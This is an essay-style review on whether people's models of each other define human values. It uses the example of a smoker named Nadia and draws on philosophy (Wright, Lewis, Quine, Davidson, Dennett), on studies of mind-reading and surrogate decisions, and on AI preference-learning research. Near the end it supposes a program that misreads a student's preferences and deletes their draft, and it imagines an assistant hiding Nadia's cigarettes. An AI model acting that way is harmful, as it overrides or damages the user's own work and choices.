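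The result still depends on the relative weight the sister and the doctor give their own evidence. If she gives hers a weight of 0.4 and he gives his 0.1, she settles at about 0.87 and he settles at about 0.78. Somebody also has to decide what the evidence means, since Nadia may have thrown away the packet only because her sister was watching.

Evidence doesn't prevent shared error either. If Nadia hides her wish to stop from both of them, each may score the evidence as 0. They will then agree perfectly on the false conclusion that she doesn't want to stop.

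### Which explains which?

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious actions and no others, but they disagree about whether the gods love these actions because they are pious, or the actions are pious because the gods love them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* describes how the philosopher Crispin Wright used this contrast to separate qualities that depend on our judgements from those that don't.

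Both sides of the argument about Nadia could accept that she wants to stop if and only if good judges would say so. Someone who thinks values are discovered would say the judges reach this verdict because she wants to stop, while someone who thinks people's models define values would say the reverse, that she wants to stop because the judges would reach it.

For colour, Wright gives priority to people's best judgements, those made by attentive people with normal eyesight who can see the object clearly in light like that of a cloudy summer's day at noon. Someone who looks at a coat under a yellow street lamp may get its colour wrong, and if the whole town sees the coat only under that lamp, everyone may get it wrong. Wright's account allows for such errors, and Cohen observes in *A Relationalist's Guide to Error About Color Perception* that a theory on which nobody could misperceive a colour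 would surely be mistaken. But in Wright's account, people can't all be wrong when conditions are at their best.

This works only if we can describe the best conditions without knowing the answer. We can describe good light without knowing what colour the coat is, but it is harder to describe a good judge of Nadia without knowing what she wants. If "knows her well" means "knows what she wants", the definition is circular again. We could require ten years of friendship instead, but parents sometimes misread their own children even after thirty years.

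Wright meets a similar problem with a person's intentions. People are usually the best judges of what they intend, provided they aren't deceiving themselves. But it is hard to define self-deception without referring to what they really intend. Wright therefore presumes that people aren't deceiving themselves unless there is evidence that they are. This seems a sensible way to treat Nadia, but it doesn't explain what would make her wrong when the presumption fails.

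Creating the best conditions for judging something can also change it. If a red chameleon is sitting on a green carpet in the dark, turning on the light gives an observer the best conditions for judging its colour but also makes it turn green. Likewise, a long, sympathetic conversation may be the best way to learn whether Nadia wants to stop, but it may also give her a resolve she didn't have before. Wright can avoid this problem by restricting the claim to cases in which the best conditions already hold, but the restricted claim doesn't cover what Nadia wants on an ordinary evening when nobody is asking.

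Johnston also raised a "missing explanation" objection, which appears in the course notes *Wright on rule-following, response-dependence, and self-knowledge* (2004). We would normally say that Nadia's sister thinks Nadia wants to stop because Nadia does want to, and it shows. But if wanting to stop consists in being someone whom people like her sister would judge to want to stop, then Nadia's wanting to stop hardly explains her sister's judgement.

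Philip Pettit's account of colour is more promising. In his view, people's responses determine which property the word "red" refers to, but the property belongs to the objects. Similarly, how people interpret each other could determine what "wanting" refers to, while something about Nadia would determine whether she wants to stop. Everyone could then be wrong about her. But people's models would define only the phrase "human values", not any particular person's values.

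### A documented misreading

In 1851, Samuel Cartwright, a physician in Louisiana, published a report describing a mental disease that supposedly made enslaved people run away. He named it "drapetomania" and recommended ways to prevent it, including whipping. Like anyone who interprets behaviour, Cartwright had to decide which actions reflected wants and which were malfunctions, and he treated escape attempts as malfunctions.

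Defenders of slavery often claimed that enslaved people were contented. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland, explained in his 1845 autobiography why enslaved people seemed to agree. One man met his owner, Colonel Lloyd, on the road and didn't recognise him. When Lloyd asked how his master treated him, the man said badly. A few weeks later, Lloyd sold him to a trader from Georgia. Because of such punishments, Douglass wrote, enslaved people nearly always told anyone who asked that they were contented and their masters kind.

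A slaveholder who asked around would therefore have found wide agreement and apparent evidence for it. If the models people openly express define a person's values, then the people Lloyd enslaved valued their situation. They plainly did not, so that version of the definition fails.

The case doesn't show that everybody can be wrong, because the enslaved people knew what they wanted and confided in each other. A defender could include their private models and say there was never real agreement. But the defender would then need a reason beyond counting opinions to trust the enslaved people's models over the slaveholders'.

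It would be hard to find a historical case in which everyone was wrong about a person, including that person. To document one, a historian would have to rely on somebody who later understood the person better, and a defender of the definition could say that new models had replaced the old ones. Yet there were good reasons to reject Cartwright's reading. A disease should have persisted in the fugitives who reached Canada, but many of them settled there and built new lives. Slaveholders also honoured their own revolution as a fight for liberty, so they were refusing to interpret enslaved people by a standard they applied to themselves.

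### Shared principles and individual verdicts

This suggests a better version of the definitional view, in which people's shared principles of interpretation define what it is to want something, but their verdicts about particular people can be wrong. Lewis (1974) developed such an account in *Radical Interpretation*. He imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history, but nothing yet about his mind. Lewis asks how those facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means, not how anyone could find out in practice.

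Lewis answers that beliefs and desires are whatever best fits our common-sense theory of persons, which he calls a "mass of platitudes". Two of his six principles matter most here. The principle of charity is to attribute to Karl the desires we would have had in his place, with some allowance for his different upbringing. The rationalization principle is to attribute to him beliefs and desires that give him good reasons for what he does.

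These principles supply a normative assumption that behaviour can't. They rule out the account that Nadia always does what she wants least, because she would then have no reason to do anything. They also count against the account that her basic desire is to do whatever she does, because nobody else seems to have that desire.

Lewis's account avoids the circle. Nadia's sister believes that a certain interpretation fits Nadia, and whether she is right depends on Nadia and the principles, not on what the doctor thinks. On this account, everyone could also misapply the principles. Cartwright would presumably have wanted to escape if he had been enslaved, so the principle of charity counted against his diagnosis even if every slaveholder accepted the diagnosis.

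In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis argues that we should interpret Karl by the scheme that works best for his kind as a whole. He compares Karl to a faulty pocket calculator. In normal calculators of that model, a certain internal state means that a particular number is in the memory. Lewis thinks the state means the same in the faulty one, even if it has different effects there. Similarly, if a brain state is a desire for fame in most people, it is a desire for fame in Karl too. What Karl wants therefore depends partly on how other people's brains work, but not on what they think of him. This could be unfair to someone whose brain is unusual, and Lewis admits that it may be unclear which group counts as a person's kind.

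### Can two interpretations both be right?

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that even complete evidence about a speaker leaves more than one acceptable interpretation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains his best-known example. A translator hears a speaker of an unknown language say "Gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", since the two are always present together. Pointing and asking "Is this the same gavagai as that?" doesn't help, because the words translated as "the same as" might mean "part of the same rabbit as".

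Quine concluded that no hidden fact makes one translation correct. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that data in any science fit several theories, yet we don't conclude from this that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that translations would still vary after we had settled on a complete theory of nature. Armstrong answered Kokotajlo's comparison with physics in much the same way.

In practice, translators choose "rabbit" because they assume the speaker thinks much as they do. Someone who defines values by mutual modelling could say we choose between interpretations of Nadia in the same way. But for Quine, such a choice is only convenient and doesn't make one reading the true one. Critics object that Quine's argument also applies to our own words, which would mean that none of us knows exactly what we mean.

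Lewis was more optimistic. If somebody proved that two very different interpretations of Karl satisfied all the known principles perfectly, Lewis would conclude that we hadn't yet found all the principles. But he accepted that sometimes, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief, no interpretation satisfies them perfectly and several compromises do about equally well. Nadia may be a similar case, because charity suggests that she values her health, while her smoking makes more sense if she also values the relief. When the best interpretations conflict, Lewis suggests attributing either only the desires that all of them include or every desire that any of them includes. An assistant would do different things for Nadia under these two policies.

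In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asks what makes a pattern real, using pictures made of 900 dots in which black bars show through varying amounts of random noise. He counts a pattern as real if it lets someone describe the dots more briefly than by listing them one at a time, even if nobody has noticed it. Wentworth and Lorell's test for values is similar, but they apply it to a record of reward signals, whereas Dennett is interested in the patterns that help people predict each other.

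In one of Dennett's examples, Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires, but Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself and Jones doesn't. Each expects some errors and treats them as noise. Suppose they predict Ella's behavior about equally well over the years. Dennett thinks that even if she kills herself, this may not show that Brown's interpretation was better, because Brown will have made other mistakes that Jones avoided. Someone who studied Ella's brain in detail might have predicted her death, but they would no longer be interpreting her through beliefs and desires.

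Dennett doesn't think an interpretation is correct just because it is popular. Believers in astrology also agree about the patterns they see, but horoscopes don't predict events well enough for anyone to get rich by betting on them. Ordinary psychology does predict what people will do, so its success can't come only from people encouraging each other to believe in it. Prediction plays the same role as the outside evidence in the calculation about Nadia, and it allows for a whole community to be wrong. But it can't settle Nadia's case if both readings of her predict the same behaviour.

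### The third corner of the triangle

Donald Davidson's *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001) seems at first to support the idea that people's models of each other define their minds. Davidson argues that a creature can have thoughts only if it communicates with others. When a child says "cow", the causes include the cow, the light from it and the activity in the child's eyes. Davidson thinks the word is about the cow because a second person also responds to the cow, and the two notice each other's responses. He calls this *triangulation*, since the two lines of response meet at the object.

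He also thinks that people have no higher standard than the one they share. Asking a third or fourth person only gives us more of the same kind of evidence. Asking whether the shared standard is correct is as pointless as it was to ask whether the metal cylinder that defined the kilogram really weighed a kilogram.

But one corner of the triangle is an object, not a person. Because cows cause people to say "cow", people can't be wrong about cows all the time, but they can be wrong about any particular cow. Davidson says that the truth of a belief about somebody's mind, including one's own, doesn't depend on anyone's believing it. By this reasoning, everyone could be wrong about whether Nadia wants to stop, but they couldn't be wrong about nearly everything that anybody wants, because then it would be unclear why their word "want" meant wanting.

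In a thought experiment of Davidson's, lightning destroys him beside a swamp and, by chance, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy goes home, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson denies that it has any thoughts at first, because it never learned what its words refer to. If he is right, scanning Nadia's brain without knowing her history wouldn't reveal what she wants. Her past dealings with other people help give her wants their content, but this doesn't make those people's opinions of her correct.

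The table compares these views on the two kinds of error. It extends Quine's argument from meanings to wants.

| View | What makes it true that Nadia wants to stop | Can she be wrong? | Can everyone be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevailing opinion | Most people model her that way | Yes | No |
| Wright's account, applied to wants | Good judges would say so under the best conditions | Yes, under poor conditions | Yes, under poor conditions |
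| Quine | Her behaviour, so far as it settles the matter | Yes, unless rival readings fit equally well | Yes, with the same exception |
| Lewis | The best scheme for people like her says so | Yes | Yes |
| Davidson | Her behaviour and history make best sense that way | Yes, but we presume she is right | Yes about her, but not about people in general |
| Dennett | The reading captures a real pattern in what she does | Yes | Yes, although rival readings may both be right |

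### Giving the person the last word

One reply to both objections is to give Nadia authority over what she values. This would prevent slaveholders from outvoting the people they enslaved. It would also break the circle, because other people's models of her values would be about her own view of them.

Davidson argues for a limited authority of this kind. Suppose a speaker says "Wagner died happy", and both he and a listener know that he thinks the sentence is true. The speaker then knows what he believes, but the listener still has to work out what he means by the words. Speakers can occasionally be wrong about what their own words mean. But someone who was generally wrong couldn't be understood at all, so an interpreter has to presume that the speaker usually knows what he means.

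This gives Nadia a special claim to be right, even when other people have evidence against her. But Davidson concentrates on beliefs and says less about desires. If she sincerely says "I want to stop", his argument gives us good reason to think she believes she wants to stop. Someone could accept all of this and still suspect that she has misunderstood her own wishes.

Davidson's remarks about psychoanalysis suggest how a person might be the final authority on their own desires and still be wrong about them for years. Davidson notes that when analysts attribute an unconscious desire to a patient, they often take it as established only when the patient comes to recognise it directly, without inferring it from evidence. A gay man who had accepted his community's view of him might later recognise that he had wanted men all along. But a suggestible patient may "recognise" whatever the analyst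 expects.

The drawback of giving Nadia complete authority is that she could never be mistaken. If her authority is limited, something other than her opinion must determine whether she is wrong. Either way, her authority doesn't settle whether her morning or her evening answer counts.

### Choosing better judges

We could instead count only the models of people who are well informed, attentive and impartial. This would exclude Cartwright, and probably the stranger who once saw Nadia smoking outside a bar. It also fits ordinary practice, since we trust an old friend's opinion of Nadia more than a passer-by's.

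But the more we require of the judges, the less their judgement contributes. Suppose they know all the facts about Nadia's behaviour, history and brain, reason without error, and apply the right principles. Their verdict then follows from the facts and principles, much as it does for Lewis, and we no longer need the judges. If they can still disagree, the definition needs a rule for choosing between them. If we require less of them, they may share a prejudice that none of them notices.

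Impartiality is also hard to define. Nadia's sister cares about her health, which may make her too ready to believe that Nadia wants to stop. A tobacco salesman has the opposite bias. We could exclude both, but the sister knows Nadia better than almost anyone.

### Accepting the circle

Steiner accepts that his approach is self-referential. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, he says that people may want an AI to reason about them in a particular way without having any deep justification for it. Davidson similarly says that we understand a speaker best when we interpret him as he intended.

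However, more than one interpretation may be self-confirming. If an assistant starts by trusting what Nadia says in the morning, she tells it to ignore her evening requests, which confirms its choice. If it starts by trusting what she says in the evening, she tells it not to hold her to what she said at breakfast, which also confirms its choice. Each starting point leads to a stable answer, like the unanimous estimates of 0.9 and 0.1.

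Steiner can reply that evidence rules out many such answers. Although he is interested in how people want others to interpret them, he calls his perspective "almost aggressively third-person" and thinks people's stories about themselves deserve weight only if impersonal facts support them. If Nadia endorses the morning view on most days and for most of each day, the facts support that starting point. But counting hours is itself a choice about interpretation. Steiner accepts that several readings may remain, so his reply means giving up a single answer.

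### Treating the models as evidence

The simplest reply is to drop the definition and treat people's models of Nadia as evidence of her values. The sister and the doctor are then like two witnesses, who can influence each other without circularity because both are describing Nadia's values, not each other's models. They can also make the same mistake. On this view, the slaveholders were biased witnesses who had frightened better-informed witnesses into silence.

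This answers both objections, but it gives up the claim that made the definitional view distinctive. We then also have to say what the witnesses are describing. Wentworth and Lorell would say it is the valuation behind Nadia's reward signals, and Lewis would say it is the set of desires that best fits our shared principles. Lewis's answer keeps part of the definitional view, because people's common practice still determines what counts as wanting something. But if two interpretations of Nadia fit the principles equally well, even perfect witnesses couldn't tell us which was right.

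## How well people judge what others want

Nadia's sister and her doctor are useful witnesses only if people are fairly good at telling what others want. Psychologists have tested this ability mostly with simple animations, and medical researchers have asked relatives to predict what a patient would choose. Researchers have to measure observers' agreement, their accuracy, and the consistency of the person's own answers separately, because observers can agree with one another and still be wrong about the person, and the person may not give the same answer twice.

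### Working back from a path to a goal

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed people 99 short animations of an alien crossing a simple maze towards one of three marked places. Each animation stopped partway, and the viewers rated how likely each place was to be the alien's goal. When the alien walked around a wall that had a gap in it, viewers rated goal A nearly twice as likely as goal B, because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap.

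Baker and colleagues think people do this by *inverse planning*. The observer imagines how somebody with each goal would plan, then reasons backwards from what the alien did:

P(goal | path) ∝ P(path | goal) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If A and B start out equally likely, and an alien heading for A is twice as likely to make the detour as one heading for B, then seeing the detour makes A twice as likely as B.

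To work out P(path | goal), the observer has to assume something about how aliens plan. In the researchers' model, aliens usually take the shortest route but sometimes make mistakes. This is a normative assumption of the kind that Mindermann and Armstrong showed to be necessary. The best version of the model had a correlation of 0.97 with the viewers' average ratings (1 would be a perfect match). A cruder rule based only on the alien's latest step reached 0.96, so most of the animations didn't require inverse planning.

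*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to desires for things that aren't there. In one scenario, a student looking for lunch walks past a Korean food truck, turns a corner, sees a Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. The 16 participants judged that he most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find a Mexican truck round the corner. Across 73 scenarios, the model's estimates correlated with people's average judgements at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. The analysis left out five of the original 78 scenarios because the student's behaviour in them didn't fit the assumption that he was rational. Nadia's behaviour in the evenings may not fit that assumption either.

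Matching an average is also easier than matching a person. Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, asked 200 people about 100 animations in which two shapes help, obstruct or ignore each other. Twenty people judged each animation. When the researchers split the viewers randomly into two halves, the halves' average judgements of the shapes' goals had a correlation of 0.92. But averaging cancels out much of the disagreement between individuals. If r is the correlation between two single observers, the correlation between the averages of two groups of k observers is roughly

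kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With ten people in each group, a result of 0.92 implies that r, the agreement between two single observers, is only about 0.53. Nadia's sister and her doctor are two such observers, so we should expect them to disagree fairly often.

A computer program generated the shapes' movements, so the researchers knew each shape's goal. Viewers identified the goals correctly 78% of the time, and correctly judged whether the two shapes were friendly, hostile or neutral 89% of the time. Their shared way of interpreting the animations still led to many mistakes.

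In everyday life, nobody supplies a list of possible goals. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), people had to think of the possibilities themselves, and their guesses varied. The model that best reproduced this variation generated only two candidate goals at a time and checked them against the observed actions. An observer who never thinks of "an hour of relief" can't use it to explain Nadia's smoking.

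These experiments support Armstrong's claim that people share a way of interpreting each other, including an assumption about how well others plan. But the shared interpretation can be wrong, as observers' errors in the study by Ying and colleagues show. Someone who believes values are a fact could say that observers are fairly good at finding the truth when there is one. However, the shapes' goals, like those of Wentworth's robot, were written in a program, and Nadia's may not be.

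### Do people in other societies see the same thing?

*Accurate judgments of intention from motion cues alone* (Barrett, Todd and colleagues, 2005) suggests that people agree about what others intend not only because they grew up in the same culture, watching the same cartoons. The researchers had pairs of Germans steer two arrowheads around a screen to act out interactions such as chasing, courting or fighting, and paid them when a third person recognised the interaction. Viewers later watched 20-second clips of the movements, with dots in place of the arrowheads, and chose between two descriptions, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. 40 German adults chose correctly 80% of the time, and 23 Shuar adults from the Amazon region of Ecuador, who had almost no experience with computers, did so 79% of the time. The two groups also made similar mistakes, most often seeing play where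 there was none.

These figures probably overstate how well people read each other in ordinary life, because the researchers kept only the 24 most recognisable of 240 recordings and the players were trying to be understood. Viewers choosing among all six kinds of interaction were right 75% of the time when players received the payment and the recordings were selected this way. In earlier experiments, where players had more detailed instructions and no such payment, viewers were right 49% of the time.

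Some states of mind are also harder to recognise across cultures than others. According to *Emotions and intentions are understood from biological motion across remote cultures*, Kreung people in Cambodia could recognise anger, fear, happiness, sadness and pride from the movements of Westerners, but did no better than chance with love. Within a society, non-autistic people can readily describe the mental states in animations made by other non-autistic people, but have difficulty with the jerkier animations that autistic people make. Armstrong's assumption β is that any human's model of any other is informative, and this evidence suggests that such models are more informative when the two people are alike.

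Societies also differ in how much weight they give to a person's state of mind. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (Barrett and Saxe, 2021) discusses a study of ten societies in which people judged a man who put poison in a well. In Los Angeles, people excused him almost completely if he had believed it was harmless. In some other societies, people judged him nearly or exactly as harshly as if he had known. Among the Ku Waru of Papua New Guinea, people in legal disputes rarely say what someone else was thinking, and argue that only God could know a person's reasons.

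Barrett and Saxe deny that some societies ignore people's mental states. In the ten-society study, differences in how each society treated particular kinds of wrongdoing explained about twice as much of the variation as differences in how much societies cared about intentions overall. In Madagascar, for example, villagers think incest brings disaster even if the couple didn't know they were related, but they distinguish killing a neighbour's chicken by accident from killing it on purpose. So the ability to recognise intentions seems widespread, while the rules about when intentions matter vary more between societies. Someone who defines values through people's shared practice would have to decide whether those rules are part of that practice.

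People are worse at modelling how others model them, which is also part of mutual modelling. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* notes that even adults struggle to work out what one person thinks about another person's thoughts. Nadia may be quite wrong about whether her sister takes her wish to quit seriously.

### Relatives who speak for patients

When patients are too ill to decide about their own treatment, doctors often ask a relative to choose what the patient would have chosen. To test how well relatives can do this, researchers describe an illness to patients who can still answer, ask whether they would want a certain treatment, and ask a relative to predict the answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) combined 16 such studies, with 19,526 predictions from 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives or other representatives. The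 predictions were right 68% of the time. They were no better when the patient had chosen the representative or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more recent studies and found a median accuracy of 71%, but the results varied widely.

| Year | Pairs | Accuracy of predictions |
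|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 401 | 74–75% on average |
| 2008 | 249 | Wives 74%, husbands 69% |
| 2009 | 2,750 | 87% for a scenario with cognitive impairment, 74% for one with pain |
| 2016 | 60 | 39% on average |
| 2017 | 235 | 71% for severe dementia, 36% for stroke |

The evidence on whether talking beforehand helps is also less clear than the 2006 review suggests. In a 1998 study of 300 pairs, predictions were more accurate when the patient had spoken in detail about end-of-life care. In the 2009 study of 2,750 pairs, such conversations made no difference. In an experiment with only 14 pairs, relatives who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia all predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who only heard a description. If that result holds up, some relatives who seem to misjudge a patient's values may only be picturing the illness differently than the patient does. This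 would fit Steiner's argument that describing what somebody wants also requires describing their picture of the world.

Most of these studies are about treatments, but one is directly about values. It compared the answers of 267 people with cognitive impairment to a 24-item questionnaire with the answers relatives gave on their behalf. The relatives generally knew which values mattered to the person, but significantly underestimated the importance of 16 of the 24. Clayton and colleagues give an accuracy of 33%, which is the proportion of items that relatives did not significantly underestimate, not the chance that a relative was right about any particular answer.

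An accuracy of 68% is hard to interpret without knowing how varied the patients' answers were. If 70% of patients would refuse a treatment, someone who always predicted refusal would be right 70% of the time without knowing anything about them. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports a more sophisticated version of this strategy, which used data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict who would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The best models were right up to 70.6% of the time, and even a model that used only demographic facts did better than people's own partners.

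Knowing a few facts about somebody and what similar people want may therefore be more useful for predicting this choice than having lived with them for decades. Critics of such predictors object that relying on other people's preferences doesn't respect the patient as an individual. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reviews this debate. The original proposal aimed to match the values patients held when they could last decide for themselves, so it depends on a decision about which of a person's answers should count.

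Relatives who decide for a patient may be trying to do what is good for the patient rather than predict what the patient would want. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study, mostly of educated white American women, in which 78% of those deciding for a patient paid more attention to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. In another study, of African-American dialysis patients, only 35% of patient-relative pairs agreed about the goals of care, and relatives who agreed with the patient were hardly more confident than those who didn't.

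Researchers can call a third of these predictions wrong only if they treat the patient's own answer as correct. Someone who believes values are a fact can accept that answer as good but fallible evidence. Treating the answer as correct also fits the version of Armstrong's theory in which a person's own models define their preferences. But if other people's models help define those preferences, a relative's prediction partly determines what the patient wants, and it is unclear how the relative could be mistaken. Yet if a woman says she would refuse a ventilator, and her husband and son both predict that she would accept one, almost everyone would conclude that they have misjudged her.

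### Assuming that others are like oneself

In 1977, Ross, Greene and House asked students at Stanford to walk around campus wearing a large advertising sign. Those who agreed thought that about 62% of other students would also agree, while those who refused thought that only about 33% would. The researchers called this tendency to overestimate how many people share one's choices the *false consensus effect*. The Many Labs 2 project repeated two other scenarios from the 1977 paper with thousands of people in 2018 and found large effects in both.

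The students' estimates are more reasonable than they look. Suppose someone knows nothing about how common a choice is and considers every percentage equally likely. After seeing one person make that choice, they should expect two-thirds of others to make it too. That person can be themselves, so if the students had known nothing else about their classmates, each group could reasonably have estimated that about 67% of others would choose as they did. But the students did know other things about their classmates. Later experiments also found that people still give their own answer more weight than a stranger's, even when they have no good reason to.

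Relatives also seem to rely on their own wishes. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) asked 153 people in relationships to make imaginary end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partner's. Participants predicted that their partner would decide much as they would. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should respect their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside.

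The false consensus effect looks like Lewis's principle of charity with too little allowance for differences between people. It supports Armstrong's view that people use their own minds to understand others, but it can also lead everyone to misread an unusual person for the same reason. If Nadia's sister, doctor and colleagues have never smoked, they may all underestimate how much the evening cigarette means to her.

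People make the opposite mistake about their political opponents. In a study published in 2012, Graham, Nosek and Haidt asked more than 2,000 Americans to fill in a questionnaire about moral concerns, sometimes as themselves and sometimes as a typical liberal or conservative would. People on both sides exaggerated how much liberals and conservatives differ. Puryear and colleagues reported in 2024 that Democrats and Republicans both overestimated how many of their opponents approve of obvious wrongs such as embezzlement.

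These judgements are about groups, so they don't show that a conservative would misjudge a liberal neighbour equally badly. But they do show that many people can agree about what others value and be wrong. If people's models of each other defined values, the definition would need a rule for excluding hostile models. The easiest rule is to compare the models with what opponents say about themselves, which again makes a person's own report the standard.

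### When a person's own answer changes

A person's own report is a good standard only if it is reasonably stable. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested this in 1990 with pairs of bets such as the following:

- an 8 in 9 chance of winning $4
- a 1 in 9 chance of winning $40

When asked to choose between two bets, 71% of participants preferred the safer one. But when asked to name a price for each, 67% priced the riskier one higher. Since these figures add up to 138%, at least 38% of participants must have chosen the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Economists call this a *preference reversal*. The usual explanation is that naming a price in dollars makes people focus more on the dollar prize. In 1979, the economists Grether and Plott set out to show that such results came from careless experiments, but they found the same pattern when participants played for real money.

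People whose preferences reverse may still have values. Hardly anyone cares about a particular bet for its own sake, and a person's choice and price could both be poor measurements of how much they value money. But no fact about money explains why pricing should be a better or worse measure than choosing. Steiner would say that neither preference is competent, because neither predicts what the person will do when the question changes.

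People may also fail to notice when somebody else changes their answer. In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26% of these switches. When they missed a switch, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes citing features that only the rejected face had. The researchers call this *choice blindness*.

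In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg gave 160 people a survey about moral questions, then secretly reversed the meaning of two of the statements they had answered. When the participants went back over their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many argued for the opposite of their original view. Strandberg and colleagues later found that false feedback about people's political opinions could shift those opinions, and that some of the change was still there a week later.

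Choice blindness makes it risky to treat Nadia as the final authority on her values. If her assistant mistakenly told her that she had chosen to keep smoking, she might accept this, explain the choice, and come to believe she had made it. If her models of herself define her values, the mistake may change those values as well as the evidence about them. A defender of that view can exclude answers that depend on deception, as Armstrong excludes judgements made under drugs, but people's ordinary beliefs about themselves also come partly from what others tell them.

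Medical choices are more serious than photographs, and they seem to be more stable. In 2014, Auriemma and colleagues reviewed studies that asked people about care at the end of life more than once. In most of the studies, more than 70% of the preferences stayed the same. This puts the relatives' 68% in a different light. Suppose that each patient has a settled preference for or against a treatment and reports it correctly 85% of the time. The patient's answers on two occasions would then agree about 75% of the time:

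0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745

If a patient's answers reflect their settled preference 85% of the time, a relative who knew that preference perfectly would match a single answer only 85% of the time. A relative who matched a single answer 68% of the time would be right about the settled preference in about 76% of cases. These numbers are only an illustration, and they assume that the patient has a settled preference. If the patient's view really changes from month to month, there is no stable preference for the relative to miss.

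People also sometimes change their answers without changing their minds. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained an AI agent to make care decisions on their behalf, and nine revised at least one stated preference over five rounds. Some did so to steer the agent's reasoning, so their revisions were partly instructions about how to interpret them. An observer who treated every revision as evidence of changed values would have misunderstood these people.

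### Why values seem steadier than choices

Questionnaires about broad values give more stable results than single choices do. In a study Milfont, Milojev and Sibley published in 2016, nearly 4,000 adults in New Zealand answered questions about their values over three years. Most people who rated a value higher than other participants did at the beginning still did so at the end.

Part of this stability comes from averaging. A questionnaire usually measures each value with several questions, and the formula for averaging observers also works for averaging answers. If single answers correlate at 0.4 with the same person's answers a year later, an average of five similar answers correlates at about 0.77. This gives some support to the view that values are a fact, because averaging would not make random noise more stable, so there must be something lasting behind the answers. But that could be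 a lasting self-image, as we would expect from Armstrong's theory, or a habit of giving respectable answers.

These correlations also compare people with each other. If everybody in New Zealand came to care less about tradition by the same amount, the correlation would not change. A high correlation therefore shows that people have kept their places relative to others, but each person's values may still have changed.

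A designer choosing a target for an AI would still do better to rely on someone's broad values than on one evening's choice. But when broad values conflict, they often don't determine what to do. Nadia might rate both health and enjoying life as very important every year for thirty years, and those stable answers still wouldn't settle whether her assistant should hide the cigarettes.

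## Teaching machines how people interpret each other

An assistant deciding what to do about Nadia's cigarettes tonight needs to distinguish what Nadia wants from her weaknesses. Her sister does this easily, using assumptions she has probably never put into words. Researchers first tried to write such assumptions into programs, then tried to have programs learn them from behaviour. Language models have since learned many of them from text.

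### Writing temptation into the planner

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, consider someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A program that treats lapses as random errors will see how frequent they are and may conclude that this person prefers to smoke. Evans and colleagues therefore gave their simulated people a specific weakness called *hyperbolic discounting*. A reward worth u that arrives after a delay d counts for only

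u / (1 + kd)

where k measures how impatient the person is. Suppose that k is 1, delays are in hours, and a cigarette at nine in the evening is worth 4 to Nadia, while going to bed at ten without having smoked is worth 6. (The numbers are invented.) At nine, the cigarette counts for 4 and the smoke-free bedtime for 3, so she smokes. At nine that morning, they counted for about 0.31 and 0.43, so she wanted to abstain. One set of values explains both preferences, provided we treat the original 6 and 4 as her values and the discounting as a mistake. The programmers supply that assumption.

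The simulated people walk around a small map looking for lunch. One takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and gives in to temptation. Another takes a longer route that avoids the shop, presumably because she expects to be tempted. From a few such walks, the program infers the walker's preferences, beliefs and impatience together. In one test, a walker chose donuts twice and reached the café once, by the longer route. The program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, whereas a version that didn't account for temptation inferred that she preferred donuts.

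Evans and colleagues also put this case to 50 people, and 54% chose the café. The margin of error was seven percentage points, so this result is compatible with an even split. People's explanations are better evidence. When 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information and had gone to the café before, they found temptation the most plausible explanation of her route. Participants who didn't know this more often suggested that she was mistaken about which shops were open or preferred one donut shop to the other. The program favoured the same explanations.

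Evans and colleagues had no independent measure of what a walker preferred, so they checked the program against human judgement. They list finding a different standard as a priority for later work. The lack of such a measure is a serious problem if values are a fact, because the human judges could be wrong. Armstrong would worry less, because he thinks the way people interpret each other is part of what defines values.

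### Learning the weakness from behaviour

Nobody can list every human weakness, and a program that assumes the wrong one can misread what a person wants. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. Most people would say that the student underestimated the work. A program that accounts only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

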